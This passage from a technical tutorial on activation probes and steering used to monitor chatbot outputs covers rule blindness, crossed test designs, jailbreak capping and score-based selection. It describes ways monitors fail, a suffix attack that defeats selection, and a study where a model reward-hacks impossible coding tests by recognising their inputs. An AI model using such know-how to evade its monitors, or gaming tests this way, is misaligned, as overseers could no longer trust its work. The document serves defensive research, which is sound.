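$$\pi = c_8 \wedge (c_2 \vee c_6 \vee c_{20}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Element $c_8$ is creating content, $c_2$ is telling someone to click or enter something, $c_6$ is telling someone to provide something, and $c_{20}$ is the presence of personal information. The text and the formula do not quite match. The text has "grant", but granting access is a different element, $c_5$. The text also treats personal information as an instruction, while $c_{20}$ is only a topic. An auditor who read only the text would misunderstand what the monitor checks, so it is safer to generate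 the formula from the text automatically.

Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank. As the model drafts the opening, the probability of $c_8$ passes its cut-off and the program marks that element as present. This alone does not satisfy the formula. A few sentences later, the draft tells the recipient to click a link and confirm an account. The program marks $c_2$ as present too, which makes the formula true, and carries out the rule's action. It can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations, although Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection.

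An element counts as present at token $t$ if the network has detected it anywhere in the last $N$ tokens. In the experiments $N$ usually covered the whole conversation, so elements from unrelated parts of a conversation can together satisfy a rule. For example, the phishing formula is true if a chatbot drafts a report and ten turns later tells the user which button to click to print it. Some formulas are also too broad, such as the one against election propaganda, which requires only content creation and electoral politics and so would cover a neutral guide to registering as a voter.

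The dosing rule could use two elements, naming a medicine and stating how much or how often to take it. If the pharmacy also lets the chatbot read out the instructions a pharmacist has printed on a label, it could add "AND NOT reading a label", since GAVEL's rules allow NOT. But if the window is as long as the conversation, reading out one label would switch the rule off for the rest of the conversation, so the pharmacy should use a short window. It would also be using an untested feature, since none of the nine published rules contains NOT.

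A developer who wants a graded score can replace the yes-or-no elements with their probabilities. For a rule that requires all the elements in a set $C_R$, the score is their geometric mean:

$$S_R = \left(\prod_{c \in C_R} P(c)\right)^{1/|C_R|}.$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6, while 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.095, so one missing element lowers the score sharply. The formula covers only rules whose elements are joined by AND. For the phishing rule, a developer could score each of the three possible pairs and take the highest score.

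Splitting violations into elements seems to improve precision. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained another classifier on activations from whole conversations of each of nine kinds of misuse. It wrongly flagged 35% of harmless conversations on subjects close to phishing, and 7% on average across the nine kinds. GAVEL flagged almost none. However, the researchers wrote their rules for those nine kinds of misuse, and GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. A deployer's own rules may divide less neatly into elements.

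GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token to a model that took 31.8, and needed about 150 megabytes of graphics memory. This adds 42 milliseconds to a 200-token reply, about the same as whitening. Most of the effort goes into defining the elements, and Rozenfeld and colleagues have released a tool that drafts elements, rules and training texts from a description of the violation. A developer still has to check that the draft covers the intended violation but not permitted behaviour.

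### Choosing the layer

Middle and later layers are a reasonable place to start. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared four ranges of layers in Mistral-7B, and layers 13 to 26 did best. Papernotes reports that the best layer for whitening depended on the policy, with earlier layers suiting rules about leaking information and middle to late layers suiting rules about transactions. Developers therefore usually use labelled data to search for the best layer.

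That search makes a monitor look better than it is. Sadhu and colleagues ran random directions through the same procedure, choosing the best of 17 positions in a small Llama model for each one. A random direction should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but these averaged 0.71 on the test texts. At some layers, a random direction happens to capture a little of the real difference between the two groups, with the right sign, and the search picks one of those layers. An AUROC of 0.75 after such a search would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor works. A developer can find the right baseline by running a few hundred random directions through the same search.

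Within a layer, the developer can use the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. The choice made almost no difference for the Internal Compliance Score, which had AUROCs of 0.952, 0.956 and 0.951 respectively. It mattered much more for Rozenfeld and colleagues, whose detector caught 95.5% of violations with attention outputs and 82.3% with activations from inside the MLP. Much of that gap came from the rule against racism, where the detector caught 100% and 31% of violations. They did not compare attention outputs with the residual stream, so their result is no reason to avoid the residual stream for a simple projection.

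### Choosing the tokens

The choice of tokens affected the Internal Compliance Score more than the choice of activation within a layer. Sadhu and colleagues compared four ways of reducing a text to one vector:

| Activations used | Mean AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.952 |
| Average over the response | 0.932 |
| Largest value of each number over all tokens | 0.885 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.853 |

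The last token does well because attention can bring it information from all the earlier text, but it is also easy to disturb. When the researchers put the rule after the case, so that the text no longer ended with the events, AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end reversed 72.4% of the correct flags, while adding an opposing sentence at the beginning changed almost nothing.

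This is a serious problem for a pharmacy, whose chatbot might name a dose and finish with "but do check with your pharmacist". A monitor that scored only the last token could pass the answer because of that ending. Long texts also cause difficulty. On DynaBench, where many conversations exceeded the researchers' 512-token limit, the last-token score did no better than guessing.

GAVEL avoids both problems by checking throughout the reply, so a harmless ending cannot erase an element it has already detected. But each additional check could raise a false alarm. As a compromise, the pharmacy could score the answer at the end of each sentence and keep the lowest score. It would then have to set the threshold using these lowest scores, because the lowest score in a compliant ten-sentence answer will usually be below the final one.

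### One direction or many

Sadhu and colleagues found little benefit in giving each rule its own direction. A single direction fitted to pairs from all 20 domains scored 0.953, against 0.952 for separate directions. Directions fitted on one domain and tested on another averaged 0.943. By a standard measure of effective dimension, the 20 directions in the smallest model amounted to about 1.5 independent ones, while 20 random directions would amount to 18. In two larger models, they amounted to between three and four. Twenty separate monitors would therefore be largely redundant, which is a reason to suspect that they measure something violations have in common rather than any particular rule.

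According to Papernotes, whitening consistently worked better with separate statistics for each policy category than with one set for all. This is probably because compliant answers about refunds and compliant answers about medical records lie in different parts of activation space, so a pooled description of "normal" has to be very wide. In a difference of means, by contrast, the effect of the subject largely cancels out if both groups cover the same subjects.

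More complicated classifiers can also combine many readings. A small neural network on the same activations as the Internal Compliance Score reached 0.966, a gain of 0.014. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses a much more complicated classifier to detect harmful prompts. It projects the last token's activation onto a refusal direction at every layer. It also trains a non-linear classifier for each layer at each of eight token positions, and keeps the most accurate ones, half as many as there are layers. For a 32-layer model, it trains 256 classifiers and keeps 16, which together with the 32 projections give 48 numbers. A random forest, which is a collection of small decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

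Llama-3.1-8B followed 43% of one set of prompt injections without this defence and 18% with it, and the defence did not make it refuse ordinary questions more often. Public datasets contain many harmful prompts, but few deployers have that many examples of their own rules being broken. For a new written rule, it makes sense to start with a projection or logistic regression and add complexity only if it improves results on separate test answers.

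### Which examples to collect

A monitor trained on labelled violations learns which differences matter, but only for the kinds of violation in the examples. If every violating answer in the pharmacy's set names a dose of painkiller, the direction may not respond when the chatbot tells someone to double their blood-pressure tablets. A monitor fitted only to compliant answers flags anything unusual, so it may catch a violation nobody foresaw. It may also flag a compliant answer to the first customer who writes in Portuguese or asks about medicine for a dog.

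The pharmacy could use both scores, flagging answers by their projection and sending those that only have an unusual distance score to a person, who would label them for the next version. A language model would have to write most of the early violations, since the logs contain so few. The same model should also write the compliant half of each pair. If the compliant answers came from the chatbot's logs and the violations from GPT-4.1, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting which model wrote the text.

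## Testing whether the monitor reads the rule

A monitor can separate violations from compliant cases almost perfectly without using the rule it is supposed to enforce. Suppose a rule tells a company to delete customers' data within 90 days, and the monitor flags a case in which the company kept the data for 400 days. The monitor's score may depend on a comparison between 400 and 90, or only on how much the case resembles other privacy violations. If it depends only on resemblance, the monitor would still flag the case under a rule that required the company to keep the data. An ordinary test set cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all of its cases in which a company keeps data for a very long time are violations.

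Sadhu and colleagues call this failure, in which the verdict stays the same when someone removes or replaces the governing rule, rule blindness. They found it in every activation probe and guard model they tested, including their own Internal Compliance Score. A developer can check for it with a few tests. It makes sense to start with the one that needs the fewest resources, which does not involve the monitored model.

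### Baselines that ignore the rule

A bag-of-words model fits a simple classifier to the word counts of a text, ignoring word order. If it sees the cases without the rules, it cannot check compliance, so a high AUROC means that the wording of the cases predicts the labels. On DynaBench, the benchmark Rachmil and colleagues used to validate whitening, a bag-of-words model reached an AUROC of 0.982 from the conversations alone.

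Sadhu and colleagues trained and tested that model on different parts of DynaBench's test set. When they trained it on the benchmark's separate training set instead, it did little better than guessing. The test set therefore contains a shortcut, but the result does not show that counting words would have beaten whitening under the same conditions.

They ran similar checks on seven public compliance benchmarks and judged four degenerate, meaning that a bag-of-words model does well and their own score does not clearly beat it. The four include OmniCompliance, the source of their 20 domains, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which combines 1,000 conversations with long lists of rules.

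| Benchmark | Bag of words (AUROC) | Internal Compliance Score (AUROC) | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | Degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | Clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | Clean |

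The shortcut can also be in the rules. For SafePyramid, a classifier could predict the labels from the rules alone, while one that saw only the conversations scored exactly 0.500. The rule lists include distractors that the conversation does not trigger, and their wording may make them easy to recognise. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents was still enough to predict their labels.

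OmniCompliance is the least clear case of the four, since the Internal Compliance Score beat the bag of words by 0.056 on it. Its original cases state the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000. Sadhu and colleagues removed that field before their main tests, but this lowered their score only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text also revealed the label. The Internal Compliance Score had little advantage on the two clean benchmarks, FlexBench and IFEval. Its lead on FlexBench was within the margin of error. IFEval uses a program to check whether replies follow formatting instructions, and the score did not beat a simple count of formatting features there in any of seven categories.

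Sadhu and colleagues also set a pass mark before running any experiment. Their score had to beat the strongest of several trivial baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. They first counted 13, but then found that their code had omitted one baseline and that another domain had passed only because of a rounding error.

The missing baseline was a direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews. It averaged 0.914 on the regulatory cases and was the strongest baseline in 14 domains, probably because descriptions of violations sound negative. The strongest baseline in each domain averaged 0.925, only 0.027 below the score's 0.952, so the score's result is much less impressive than it appears.

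The pharmacy should run the same comparison on its own answers. If a bag-of-words classifier catches nearly every answer that names a dose, the pharmacy may not need an activation monitor for that rule. A similar AUROC from the activation monitor would be no evidence that the monitor uses the rule.

### Removing and replacing the rule

Next, the developer can keep the cases the same and change the rule. Sadhu and colleagues did this with OmniCompliance, refitting their score from scratch each time.

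| Text given to the model | Mean AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Case with its correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no case | 0.563 |

Deleting or replacing the rule caused no significant drop in any domain, while removing the case caused significant drops in 19. The results of deleting the rule were almost the same in four larger models, although two Qwen models showed very small but significant drops in two domains each. The activations did contain some information about the rule. A probe could detect fairly well whether the rule and the case were on the same topic, but this information was unrelated to whether the case broke the rule.

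Removing the rule cannot by itself prove that a monitor ignores it. If the labels can be predicted without the rule, even a monitor that uses the rule would perform just as well when it is removed. The developer also needs cases in which the rule changes the correct answer. SafePyramid contains pairs of cases with identical conversations but different policies, so only the policy determines whether there is a violation. On these pairs, the Internal Compliance Score had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level.

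Some guard models accept a list of written rules along with the text, and a developer can test them by deleting only the rule that the text breaks, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test on unsafe examples. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, correctly answered "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

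Li and colleagues then built their own guard, Latent Policy Guard, to follow the supplied rules more closely. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the broken rule in 182 cases the guard had flagged, and the verdict changed in 44.5% of them. When they instead replaced the rule with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1%. Yet the guard gave the correct list position of the broken rule 91% to 95% of the time. It could apparently match a case to a rule on the same topic, but what the rule required had little effect on the verdict. An auditor should therefore not treat the guard's citation of a rule as evidence that the rule determined the verdict.

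### Crossing rules with scenarios

Changing the rule while keeping the case fixed leaves another shortcut. If permissive rules always go with compliant labels and prohibitive rules with violations, a probe can predict the label from the kind of rule alone. Sadhu and colleagues had this problem when they paired each of 208 cases with one rule of each kind. Probes trained on these pairs reached AUROCs of up to 0.943, but they could not tell whether the probes had used the cases at all.

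A crossed design removes both shortcuts. For example, a test can apply each of the rules "delete within 90 days" and "keep for at least 90 days" to a company that kept its data for 400 days and to one that kept it for 30 days.

| | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

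Each rule appears once with a violation and once with a compliant case, and so does each retention period. A detector that uses only one of them can do no better than chance. Adding a separate score for each does not help either. Suppose the suspicion score is $S(r,c) = f(r) + g(c)$, where $f$ depends only on the rule and $g$ only on the case. Then

$$S(\text{delete},400) - S(\text{delete},30) = g(400) - g(30) = S(\text{keep},400) - S(\text{keep},30).$$

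The left side subtracts a compliant case's score from a violation's, and the right side does the reverse. If the detector ranks the two companies correctly under one rule, it must therefore rank them wrongly under the other by the same amount. The same argument applies to the columns, so the AUROC within these four cases is exactly 0.5. A linear probe can do better only if the model has already combined the rule and the case by the layer whose activations the probe uses.

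Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets of four, covering eight regulatory domains. Their sets are harder than this example because both rules in a set use the same numbers. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps those limits. The cases describe a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The correct labels follow from comparing the numbers, so they do not depend on anyone's judgement.

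| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Whitening | 0.498 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe retrained on crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
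| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Independent coin flips would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of sets. Most of the fast detectors did worse, as one would expect if they tend to give the same verdict to several cases in a set. Some detectors were at a disadvantage. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed safety categories and never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. Sadhu and colleagues also ran the whitening detector with its original categories and thresholds, without calibrating it to the new rules.

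The retrained probes were the most likely to succeed because they were trained directly on crossed cases. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they performed at chance. The best result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.616, and a small neural network trained on Qwen3-8B's activations reached 0.670. Larger models may combine more of the rule and the case internally, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

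The step-by-step judge shows that the benchmark is solvable, but Sadhu and colleagues tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported percentage and its confidence interval (58.9% to 85.4%) match 29 correct sets out of 39, so one set apparently went unscored. The judge also used far more computation than when it answered with a single token, and the researchers did not test a fast detector with the same computing budget. The result therefore does not show that this task requires written reasoning, or that written reasoning would be enough for rules with vaguer terms than a dollar limit.

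### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A monitor for general harm can fail in a similar way by responding to the topic of a request instead of what the user wants done. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one user might want to deploy a malicious program and another to analyse it after an attack.

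For each of five open models, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. On a broad test with new requests, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.996 and 0.999. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a harmless one. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

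A developer who relied on the broad test would have expected almost no false alarms. Its harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests designed to trigger unnecessary refusals, and the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of them.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless match in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores from different pairs overlapped. A legitimate question about malware can score higher than a harmful request on a milder subject, so no single threshold works well for both subjects. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average error rate was still 23% to 33%. More flexible classifiers trained on the original broad examples blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

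Schwarz uses "Entanglement Wall" to mean that a probe separates broad examples very well but loses much of its accuracy on matched pairs and still makes many errors after the developer resets its threshold. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had fixed in advance, and the other two gave mixed results.

Training on matched pairs largely restored the distinction. In the three models Schwarz tested, the new classifiers had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further collections. The activations therefore contained useful information that the classifiers trained on broad examples had not used. However, a bag-of-words classifier trained on matched pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.955. Language models had drafted the requests, so the classifiers may have learned patterns in how those models write. The pairs may also be less closely matched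 than intended, since an automated judge found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of its assessments.

The pharmacy could face the same problem if its compliant examples rarely mention doses. Its monitor might then block an answer that explains why children's doses depend on weight and refers the parent to the pharmacist. The training and test sets both need compliant answers like this one.

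### Making the verdict depend on the rule

Rule blindness matters most when rules change often or differ between customers. A pharmacy with one stable dosing rule can use a monitor that ignores the rule's text, as long as it separates what the rule allows from what it forbids. Matched pairs work well for this, but the pharmacy would have to relabel its examples and retrain the monitor whenever the rule changed.

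There is less evidence that training can produce a fast monitor that follows changing rules. The best retrained probe reached only 0.670 on the crossed cases. Sadhu and colleagues also built a direction from examples in which the rule varied, and removed the part that overlapped with the refusal direction. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.605, and in 19 of 20 domains it did worse than random directions put through the same search.

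Developers of guard models have tried similar training on a larger scale. The training data for *SingGuard* (2026) include edited rules, for example with an exemption added or the scope narrowed, and the label is recalculated after each edit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images and tests each one under a policy that allows it and another that blocks it. Several existing guards recognised the risky content but gave the same decision under both policies. Guards trained on such data might do better on crossed text, but they would still need a separate test.

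Another approach is to keep the rule out of the probe. GAVEL puts the rule in a logical formula, so changing the formula changes what the program flags. Its verdict can still be wrong if the detectors make mistakes. GAVEL raised almost no false alarms in its main tests, but Rozenfeld and colleagues found that it flagged 8.8% of a sample of ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They do not appear to have tested it on crossed rules and scenarios, so its resistance to rule blindness is inferred from its design rather than measured.

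The logic would work better for some rules than for others. The detectors for the dosing rule only have to recognise what an answer mentions, but a detector for "kept too long" in the data-retention rule would have to compare the number of days with the limit, which fast probes failed to do in the crossed test. It would be safer to have a program extract the number from the text and make the comparison in ordinary code.

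A deployer could also send flagged answers to a model that reasons before giving a verdict. Reasoning helped in both the crossed test and the rule-deletion test by Li and colleagues. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that reasoning corrected more wrong verdicts than it introduced at almost every step of training a guard to apply written policies.

Such judges still make many mistakes when they have to apply a long policy. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to identify every broken rule in policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts. Deciding whether an answer breaks one named rule is easier, so the pharmacy should ask the judge about its dosing rule separately.

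The judge can correct only the cases it receives. Suppose the first monitor flags long retention periods whatever the rule is. Under "keep for at least 90 days", it would flag a company that kept its data for 400 days, and the judge could clear that case. But it would pass a company that deleted its data after 30 days, and the judge would never see that violation. To find such missed violations, the deployer would also have to send the judge a random sample of the answers the monitor passed.

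## Acting on the reading during generation

A monitor's score affects the answer only if a program acts on it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is halfway through an answer about a child's painkiller when the score falls below the threshold. The program can log the event and let the answer continue, or it can stop the answer, replace it with a prepared reply, or hold it for a pharmacist. It can also have the model write several answers and choose the one with the best score, or steer the activations to change the rest of the answer.

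The choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm does, because most alarms will be false if violations are rare. If the chatbot writes 1,000 answers a day and 10 of them break the dosing rule, a monitor that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the compliant answers raises about 60 alarms, 50 of them false.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Log the score | Storage, and the time someone spends reading the log |
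| Stop the answer | The customer loses a good answer partway through |
| Replace the answer | The customer gets a referral they did not need |
| Choose among candidates | The computation for the extra answers, and perhaps a slightly worse answer |
| Send to a reviewer | A delay for the customer and a few minutes of a pharmacist's time |
| Steer | A changed answer, possibly a worse one, which nobody may notice |

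A prepared reply works well for the dosing rule. If the monitor wrongly flags an answer about opening hours, the customer is told "Let me pass you to our pharmacist", which does little harm and which Mira can say in her own voice. False alarms matter more for a coding assistant, which would soon lose its users if it broke off 5% of its compliant answers. An operator can also use two thresholds, sending mildly suspicious answers to a reviewer and stopping only the most suspicious.

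Every action except logging requires the program to hold back text until it has a score. Otherwise, a parent could read a dose before the program stops the answer. The program could avoid this by releasing the answer one sentence at a time, with a short delay.

### Choosing among candidate answers

A model that samples its words at random can write several answers to the same question, and the program returns the one that scores highest. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with their Internal Compliance Score. On 541 instruction-following prompts from IFEval, the highest-scoring replies passed a mechanical check 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones. The same direction, without refitting, gave a gain of 11.5 points on regulatory advice in six domains, where a language model judged the replies.

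The gain on IFEval may seem surprising, since the score had an AUROC of only about 0.62 at separating good from bad replies to the same prompt. But selection needs only a small advantage. Suppose there are two candidates, each with an independent chance $p$ of passing. The choice matters only if exactly one of them passes, and the score then picks that one with a probability equal to its AUROC, $A$. The gain over a random pick is

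$$G = 2p(1-p)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is 6 percentage points when $p = 0.5$ and $A = 0.62$. It falls to about 2 when $p = 0.9$, because the two candidates usually both pass.

Sadhu and colleagues found the same dependence in a simpler test, in which they sampled five verdicts from a model on a regulatory case and used the score to pick one. The smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 54.1% with a random pick to 87.2%. Qwen2.5-7B was already right 84.2% of the time and reached 86.2%, close to the 87.3% a perfect selector would have reached.

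Selection suits an unreliable monitor because each candidate is text the model would have written anyway. To save computation, the pharmacy could generate extra candidates only after the first answer triggers an alarm. It should still apply the threshold to the selected answer, since all five answers might name a dose. Selection fails against a capable attacker. When Sadhu and colleagues used the model's internals to search for a suffix that raised the score, the gain from selection disappeared. They recommend the method only where nobody is trying to defeat it.

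### Steering and capping

In its simplest form, steering adds the same multiple of a direction to the activation of every token at a chosen layer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,\hat v,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat v$ is the direction, with length one, and $s$ is the strength. The later layers work from the altered vector, which changes the probabilities of the next token. The shift is the same whether or not the original activation was a problem.

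Activation capping makes a change only when the projection leaves a set range, and moves it back to the nearest limit. For a lower limit $\tau$, also called a floor, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, \hat v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

If the projection is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation stays as it was. Replacing "min" with "max" gives an upper limit.

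Suppose the pharmacy sets a floor at 0.707, the midpoint threshold from its two-number example, and a token has the activation (0.2, 0.1). Its projection is 0.3 × 0.707 = 0.212, which is 0.495 below the floor. The program adds that much of the direction:

$$(0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.495 \times (0.707,\ 0.707) = (0.55,\ 0.45).$$

The corrected activation projects to 0.707. Its two coordinates still differ by 0.1, because the correction changes the activation only along the direction. The activation (1, 0.5), which scored 1.06, is unchanged. Adding a fixed 0.495 along the direction to every token's activation would have moved it to (1.35, 0.85), even though it needed no correction.

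Capping leaves a corrected token on the boundary between compliant and violating. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two rules that move the token further into the compliant side. One moves any token below the threshold to a target well inside the acceptable range. The other reflects it across the threshold. In the pharmacy example, the token at (0.2, 0.1) is 0.495 below the threshold, so reflection would move it to (0.9, 0.8), which is 0.495 above.

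The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models against those instructions. Selective rules and uniform addition both restored much of the honesty and compassion. Uniform addition reduced general abilities the most. It also made the models repeat themselves a lot over conversations of five or ten turns, while the selective rules caused much less repetition. Reflection preserved abilities best, and moving tokens to a target reduced them somewhat when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty.

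An operator who caps activations should record each projection before the correction. A projection measured at the same layer after the correction can never be below the floor, so it would look normal even if the text were getting worse. Ding and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch between projection and text quality when they pushed Qwen back towards the Assistant.

### Capping towards the default Assistant

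The best-known test of capping used the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many played characters to the model's ordinary Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* reports results for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. After varying the position and number of capped layers, they chose layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

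To set the floor, they collected the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and the rest from models taking on other characters or traits. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors, and the 25th best balanced safety and ability in both models. They say this value is close to the Assistant's own average. If the percentiles are counted up from the least Assistant-like answers, this is surprising, because the default Assistant should score higher than most of the characters. The percentiles may instead be counted down from the most Assistant-like answers. A developer copying the method should therefore compare the floor directly with the Assistant's average projection.

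The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model. The same questions without the character produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in relative terms, which would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

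The researchers used four benchmarks to measure how capping affected the models' abilities: 541 problems from IFEval for following instructions, 1,400 from MMLU Pro for general knowledge, 1,000 from GSM8k for mathematics and 171 from EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss in either model, and some settings slightly raised some scores. But they chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat worse on new material.

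They also replayed several conversations with capping on, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts, but the capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but the capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. Each example is a single conversation, chosen because the uncapped model behaved badly in it.

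A floor calibrated in English might interfere much more with answers in other languages. Typical answers in the non-English languages that Yoo and colleagues tested fall below that floor, so capping would alter them even when they were harmless. Nobody appears to have measured how this affects their quality.

### Capping a model that is supposed to play a character

A floor on the Assistant Axis pushes the model towards its default character, which may be the wrong one. Mira is supposed to be cheerful and plain-spoken, and a narrator in a horror game is supposed to be much further from the Assistant than Mira is. If a character's normal activations lie below the floor, the program will continually correct the model even when it is playing the character correctly.

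Capping does not necessarily end role-play. In the replayed insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the information broker but offered ethical alternatives or refused outright. That is a good result when the character is harmful. Examples like this are the only evidence available about role-play under capping. None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character, so a small loss of Mira's warmth would not have shown up in them.

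The pharmacy could set a lower floor, based on the projections of Mira's good answers instead of the Assistant's average. This would leave her usual voice unchanged and still catch a jailbreak that pushed the model much further from the Assistant. It would not stop her from drifting back into the default Assistant, because that raises the projection. To prevent that, the pharmacy could add an upper limit on the Assistant Axis or a floor on a direction built for Mira. The same formula allows either, but there are no published results for either on a character like hers.

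It should collect the activations for any such direction while the model is playing Mira. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the active persona, which changes how steering and probes work. This may not apply to every property. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe trained on the helpful assistant's choices between tasks could also predict and steer the choices of very different characters.

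### Steering a model towards its written rules

Fewer studies have tried to enforce a written specification this way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (October 2026) worked on reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose tests contradicted the task, so no program that did the task properly could pass. The model could submit such a program anyway or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs.

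The model attempted each of 30 such problems twice and cheated in 27% of the 60 runs. As a check on ability, it also attempted the original versions with correct tests and solved 75%.

Their simplest remedy was a written specification in the prompt, with instructions to report impossible tests instead of looking for a trick, to prefer an honest failure to a dishonest success, and to cite the relevant principles before writing any code. Cheating fell to 2% (one run in 60).

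The researchers then tried to get the same effect from activations at layer 35, without the specification in the prompt. They built a hacking direction from 24 earlier runs in which the model had cheated. Within these runs, they compared sentences of reasoning that moved towards a hack, and sentences that declined one, with the rest of the reasoning in the same run. This gave one direction for hacking, $\hat v_h$, and one for declining, $\hat v_d$. The final direction was their difference, rescaled to length one:

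$$u = \frac{\hat v_h - \hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h - \hat v_d \rVert}.$$

A high projection is bad here, so they set an upper limit on it. They chose a cap partly because brief peaks in the projection predicted a coming hack better than its average did.

A second direction came from moments when the model cited its specification. Meek and colleagues ran the model with the specification in the prompt and marked the parts of its reasoning that referred to it. They subtracted the average activation over the remaining reasoning in each run from the average over the citing parts, then averaged these differences over the runs:

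$$v_{\text{spec}} \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal R}\big[\mu(C_r) - \mu(R_r)\big],$$

where $C_r$ is the citing reasoning in run $r$, $R_r$ is the rest and $\mu$ is the average activation. They left out labels such as "ARH1", the name of the first principle, so that the direction would not simply represent the label. Of 146 runs, 141 cited the specification at least once.

For a third method, they trained a vector directly. They adjusted it until 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack became unlikely and six short statements of honest intent became likely.

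| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, capped at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Hacking direction, subtracted at strength 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
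| Specification direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Specification direction, added at strength 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

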